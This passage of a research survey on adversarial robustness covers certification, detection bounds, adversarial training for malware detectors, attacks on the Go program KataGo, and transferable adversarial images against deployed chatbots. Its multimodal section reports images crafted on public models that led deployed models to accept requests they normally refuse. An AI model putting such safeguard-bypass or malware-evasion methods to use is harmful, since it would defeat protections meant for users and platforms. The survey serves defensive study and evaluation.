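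The number of dimensions alone doesn't cause the failure, either. Shafahi and colleagues imagine enlarging handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block. The images then have four times as many dimensions, but every ℓ2 distance doubles, including the distance an attacker has to cover. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 was also far harder to defend than digits enlarged to about the same number of values, which they attribute to the greater variety of the photographs.

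Gilmer and colleagues tested how much robustness the geometry allows on real digits. They constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), later work proved that adversarial examples can be avoided if each class occupies a small enough region.

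### What human vision proves

People classify most of these images correctly, which is the simplest evidence that robustness is possible. The earlier estimate from Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that people would correctly label about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, while the best network gets 73.71%.

That comparison overstates human robustness, because nobody can run PGD on a human brain. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite experiments in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people, especially when the attacker computed the changes using a robust network.

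But people's judgment also defines the correct label, so when a change makes people see a different animal, a network that agrees with them has not really failed. Human fallibility therefore doesn't explain the network's errors on images that people still label correctly.

### Robust learning may take too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn favor the computational explanation. They first show that a shortage of data alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a robust classifier exists, then under a standard assumption about the data, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one from relatively few examples, though that number can still be large. For the two-class problem that Schmidt's group used to show that robustness needs more data, this learner needs examples in proportion to the number of pixel values.

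They then construct a task on which ordinary learning is easy but robust learning is infeasible. Both classes look like random noise except in a few hidden directions, where they are far apart. A classifier that uses those directions is very robust. A simple linear rule also separates the classes, but small changes to the input make it misclassify.

The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include gradient descent and most other standard methods. Because the hidden directions barely affect these averages, the number of averages an algorithm needs to find a robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Training would therefore find the fragile rule quickly but would not find the robust one in any practical amount of time. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues,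 2018), bases the hardness on a standard cryptographic assumption instead.

These tasks are artificial, however, and nobody has shown that photographs hide their classes in this way. If human vision resists small changes, some efficient natural process produces that resistance. Computational hardness could also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a problem in which adversarial examples exist but take too much computation to find. Attackers have not faced this difficulty with image classifiers so far.

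### Or far more parameters

Today's networks may simply be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. They consider models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means the models have partly memorized it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of such a model is at least about

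$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each and $p$ parameters. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but the constant is then around $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Bringing it down to about 1 takes $nd$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke guess that ImageNet images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. From this they estimate that a robust network would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, though they call the reasoning highly speculative. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$.

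Model size is at best a necessary condition for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke's law calls for about 154 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million and still reaches only 57.14% robust accuracy without extra images. Bubeck and Sellke also note that stopping training before the model memorizes the noise could avoid the law.

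The law's dependence on $d$ comes from isoperimetry, an assumption that smooth functions of the data hardly vary from one example to the next. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) stresses that the proof relies heavily on this assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and proves only a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which no longer requires a larger model for larger images.

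### Why a good detector would be a breakthrough

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, robust detection can handle perturbations at most twice as large as robust classification can. Many designers had turned to detection because recognizing an altered image seemed easier than labeling it correctly.

Start with a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on some image. It labels the unaltered image correctly, and for every altered version within $\epsilon$ it either rejects the image or labels it correctly. To build a classifier that never rejects anything:

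1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the incoming image for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The original is then within $\epsilon/2$ of the incoming image, and the detector accepts the original, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

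Nobody could run this classifier, because the search in step 2 would take far too long. But it needs no additional training data, so it is a useful check on detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outside data had about 79%.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where designers had reported only error rates, he subtracted them from 100%. For a detector from Raghuram's group, 5% ordinary errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms leave at least 56%. Five of the results were:

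| Detector | Data and budget | Robust accuracy claimed, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The figures reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known, yet none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, the figures were wrong, and attackers had already broken several of these detectors. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust, since Roth's detector passes even though Tramèr's group had defeated it completely in 2020.

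The argument assumes that slow classifiers are no easier to make robust than fast ones. If the obstacle is computation, as Bubeck and colleagues suggest, an impractically slow robust classifier would be less surprising, and so would a good detector. Tramèr replies that the obstacle seems to be a lack of data, as the work of Schmidt's group suggests. The proof also doesn't cover patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality used in the last step.

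### Randomized smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on a defense's robustness, while a certificate proves a lower bound. The method that works on the largest networks is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact size of its guarantee. For each image, the defender does the following:

1. Make thousands of copies and add fresh random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value.
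2. Classify all the copies with an ordinary network and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, work out a lower limit $p_A$ on the probability of that label and an upper limit $p_B$ on the probability of any other.
4. Compute the certified ℓ2 radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms in the bracket are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

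The guarantee holds because an attacker who changes the image only shifts the center of the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of the correct label then falls from $p_A$ to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a shift of 1 can lower the winning class's share of the vote from 99% to no less than 63%, and a shift of 1.16 can lower it to 50%, where the vote may change. The argument doesn't depend on the network's gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the result.

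A corner of the 8/255 cube, where all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have changed by the full 8/255, is at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original. This is outside the certificate, which covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 5.3/255. At 1.74, the worst-case probability of the correct label is about 12%. A real network might still answer correctly there, but Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone can't certify anything beyond the sphere. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but they fall because heavier noise also obscures the image.

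The defender can only estimate the probabilities, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. This also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies got the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above about 0.9993. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that gives a radius of 1.60, still short of the corner.

### How much can researchers certify?

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reported these figures for ImageNet in 2019, choosing the best $\sigma$ for each radius:

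| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 100 pixel values by about 25 steps each on the 0–255 scale. In 2023, Carlini and others raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

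Progress since then has been gradual. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the diffusion model's output. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by 2.7% at radius 0.75 and 3.8% at radius 1.00, the best results at those radii. A 2019 method was still better at radii below 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses among several noise levels instead of using one for every image, which improves results at both small and large radii.

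Other certificates trace the range of values each layer of a network can take when the input varies within the budget. They can target ℓ∞ changes directly, but they need special training and too much memory for large networks. Tramèr lists 33% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a classifier from 2020. The best adversarially trained network of 2021 kept 66.56% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified figure.

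### Does a certificate make a system secure?

*Position*, a 2025 paper by Cullen and colleagues, argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that gives every input the same answer with 75% probability would receive a certificate everywhere and be useless. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that nearby inputs get the attacker's label too.

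The paper also raises practical objections. An attacker may rotate the image or use a norm other than the certified one. Certificates can show an attacker where to search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted users to see them. They worry most about "security theater", in which a company drops its other precautions because it hears the word "guarantee".

Defenders of certification can reply that a correct certificate, unlike almost every other claim in this field, can't be broken within its stated terms. If the original image is labeled correctly and has a certified radius of 1.16, no attack that changes it by less than 1.16 can produce a wrong label. A certified adversarial example is possible only if the attacker went outside that radius or the original had no correct certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics and acknowledge the view that partial protection is better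 than none.

The two sides differ mainly over what a user can conclude from a single image. Certified accuracy is measured on test images whose true labels are known, but a company that receives a photograph from a stranger sees only the version that arrives, not the original. At a radius of 1.0, the 2019 ImageNet classifier protects 37% of photographs, and the company can't tell from a certificate on the incoming image whether the original was one of them.

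## Do the same failures appear outside image benchmarks?

Almost all the defenses described so far protect image classifiers against small changes to pixels. Malware detectors, game-playing programs and chatbots face attackers with different goals and limits, so they are a good test of how far the image results generalize.

### A changed program still has to run

A malware detector classifies program files as malicious or benign. The attacker wants to get a malicious file past the detector, and the file must still do its damage afterward.

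A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, like a pixel value. Raising a pixel from 116 to 117 makes it imperceptibly brighter. But on ordinary PC processors, the instruction byte 116 means "jump if equal" and 117 means "jump if not equal", so the same change makes the program jump exactly when it shouldn't. Lucas, Pai and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that changing one byte without regard to the others would probably make the whole file useless. A limit of 8/255 per byte would therefore allow mostly broken programs, and it would also rule out harmless changes, such as adding a large block of code that never runs.

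Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, replace the budget with four requirements:

- The attacker has an automatic way to make the change.
- The program keeps its original behavior.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change survives ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

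Gradients are also harder to use. Many detectors first reduce a program to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. The gradient shows which features to alter, but a working program with exactly the desired list may not exist, because adding code that has one useful feature usually adds others.

Pierazzi and colleagues got around this by copying code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, in places where it never runs. They attacked DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a hardened version that limits how much any single feature can count. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 and the hardened version caught 4,108. Every caught app that the attack software could rebuild without crashing then evaded the detector that had caught it. The hardening forced the attacker to add more features, but that is a small obstacle when nothing limits how many can be added.

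### Training detectors on altered malware

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defenses against twelve attacks and found that most methods borrowed from images, with the exception of adversarial training, worked poorly on malware.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation when the inputs are programs, because every altered file must still work. Lucas and colleagues needed between 30 seconds and a few hours to make each one. They spread the work over 13 servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days.

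Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a detector that turns each Windows file into a picture and adapts every month to new malware. They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD changes the picture directly, and usually no working program matches the result. MalGuise changes the program itself while preserving its behavior, and needs only the detector's score.

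The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training on the same type of attack:

| Study | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | Moves blocks of code | 90% | 5% |
| Lucas and colleagues | Swaps instructions for equivalent ones | 26% | 6% |
| Lucas and colleagues | Changes bytes that never run | 84% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD on the picture | 100% | 3.2% |
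| Li and colleagues | MalGuise | 13% | 5.1% |

These are large improvements, but protection against one attack may not extend to another. Li and colleagues found that training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, and PGD still succeeded every time against detectors trained on MalGuise. Detectors trained on PGD could also be vulnerable to PGD with a larger budget. At one alarm setting, an attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 70% of the time against a detector trained at 2/255, compared with 9% against one trained at 8/255.

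The failure against MalGuise matters more in practice because MalGuise produces programs that run. A detector could do very well on the standard PGD test yet be no safer from actual malware. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) also found that training on gradient-based changes did little against realistic ones. Training on realistic changes reduced the attack's success rate to zero on held-out files, though only for one model and one set of attacker abilities.

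In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), however, Android detectors retrained on one realistic attack usually resisted the others too. Lucas and colleagues trained one detector on three attacks at once, and against each attack it did nearly as well as their best detector for that attack. Realistic attacks may have more in common with one another than with PGD.

Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of their detector caught, so their results leave out the harder cases. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, so its 13% success rate here before adversarial training reflects this detector's design more than the attack. Training on the larger PGD budget also lowered the share of unaltered malware the detector caught by 10 to 16 percentage points.

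### Do ensembles work better on malware?

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, compared a single adversarially trained network with two ensembles on two collections of Android apps. They trained the first ensemble on the strongest of four attacks for each app. The second also gave its members different attacks to learn from, to make them more varied. The test attack combined five gradient-based methods, repeatedly keeping whichever did the most damage. The table shows how much malware each detector still caught, and how often it wrongly flagged harmless apps:

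| Detector | Drebin, caught under attack | Drebin, false alarms | Androzoo, caught under attack | Androzoo, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 0.32% | 0.63% | 0.48% |
| One hardened network | 63.13% | 3.66% | 19.13% | 2.13% |
| Ensemble | 36.13% | 4.96% | 36.50% | 4.32% |
| More varied ensemble | 51.00% | 3.69% | 30.13% | 3.65% |

The single network does better than the ensembles on Drebin but worse on Androzoo. However, the ensembles also raise many more false alarms on Androzoo, with the first ensemble raising about twice as many as the single network. A detector that flags more apps of every kind will also catch more altered malware, so a fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate fixed.

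Ensembles therefore don't do clearly better here than on images. All of their robustness could come from adversarial training, as in the most robust image ensembles. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble can beat its best member if the members are already fairly robust, but they offer no guarantee if the members are weak. This fits what Warren He's group found when it combined weak image defenses.

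The attack may also be less dangerous than these figures suggest, because the evasion rates include many apps that would not harm anyone. Li and Li checked eight altered apps whose originals ran in their test environment. Only three still ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed.

Other defenses keep changing their configuration so that the attacker faces a moving target. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several such defenses on Android and Windows malware. Attackers could still evade them at high rates, either by transferring examples from other models or by querying the defense.

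### Superhuman Go programs

In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though Go looks like an easier place to build a robust system. The best programs play far better than any person, an opponent can make only legal moves, and programs already train against strong opponents as they learn the game. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect. People can learn both to use this "cyclic" attack and to defend against it.

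Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Training on known traps.** KataGo's developer had begun some of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo.
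- **A different architecture.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three defenses did well against old attacks. The first never lost to the original attacker, and in the second, KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained on. But the best newly trained attackers won 92% of games against the first defense, 90% against the second and 78% against the third.

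The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in "visits". The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, while the transformer needs 32,768 to reach top human level.

| Defense | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known traps, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known traps, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
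| Known traps, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search clearly helps the defended program. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another attacker, however, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took about a quarter of the computation used for the defended program, and training several other attackers took less than a tenth.

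Most of the successful attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. To a person, these variants look similar and are no harder to avoid. The defended programs had learned to recognize particular variants but not the general idea behind them, much as an image classifier trained on one kind of change can fail on another.

Gradient masking can't explain these failures, because the attackers could see the output of KataGo's network for a position but could not compute gradients through it. The Go results are therefore good evidence that a defense can fail even when its gradients are sound and its average performance is superhuman.

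Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a successful defense. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. But producing that collection is difficult. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### Language models and chatbots that read images

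Nasr and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated twelve defenses for language models and found the same gap between claimed and actual protection.

Adversarial images also fool multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested deployed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Meta. They had no access to the models' weights, so they crafted altered images on publicly available models and relied on the attacks transferring to the deployed ones. They usually limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range, the same limit as on CIFAR-10.

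| Effect on the model | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a genuine historical photograph fake | 6 | 37.5% to 100% |
| Fails to recognize a public figure | 4 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Names the particular wrong person the attacker chose | 4 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Accepts an image request it would normally refuse | 3 | 70% to 100% |

The models followed their instructions, and their answers were consistent with how they had interpreted the input, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address the problem.

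The attacks worked less well on pictures with prominent text, which the models could often still read. The changes were sometimes visible to an attentive user. When the researchers lowered the maximum change per pixel to 4/255 of the full range, attempts to make a model name a chosen person almost never succeeded. The photograph test used only eight pictures, and the study did not cover the newer models that most of the companies have since released.

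Zhang and colleagues tested deployed products rather than published defenses, so their experiments don't refute any particular robustness claim. They draw on the same re-evaluations of image defenses to conclude that no available defense combines practical robustness, a mathematical guarantee and scalability to large models, and they don't expect this to change soon.

They also note that an attacker can test many images privately before using one, so even a defense that stops 95% of attempts may not be enough.

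Their practical suggestions therefore concern the system around the model. A model's description of an image may reveal that it is processing the "wrong" picture. Cameras could attach cryptographic proof of where an image came from. Platforms could limit how widely they spread a model's claims about images, or label those claims as possibly manipulated.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A common objection is that white-box tests are too harsh because real attackers don't work that way. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues studied the gap between research and industry practice and found no real attacker who had computed gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics carried out some of the recorded "real-world"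 attacks without malice, and that it is often unclear who else would want to.

The objection is strongest for systems that outsiders can't easily study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in. An attacker normally can't access the detector's weights or conveniently query it. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, which makes many gradient-based changes impossible. On this view, a resource-intensive defense against gradient attacks brings little benefit.

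An attacker doesn't need the defended model's gradients. Zhang and colleagues fooled commercial models by computing gradients on public ones. The Go attackers and MalGuise used only the outputs of the systems they attacked. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, which requires no gradients. A defense that relies on keeping the model's weights secret can fail against any of these methods.

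The other reply is Kerckhoffs' principle of not relying on secrecy. A company can't be sure its model's weights will never leak, and it can't make them secret again if they do. Attackers may also be able to work out the secret themselves. Rashid and Such showed that an attacker could recover important settings of moving target defenses by probing them, and Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian recovered all three of the defense's secrets.

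The lack of recorded cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector misses every successful evasion, and a file that got through doesn't show whether its author used gradients, random search or guesswork.

Still, the objection is right that a white-box attack succeeding 90% of the time doesn't mean 90% of real attempts will succeed. A company whose attackers use cruder methods may have more urgent problems to fix. But most of the re-tested image defenses claimed white-box robustness, and testing that claim requires giving the attacker full access.
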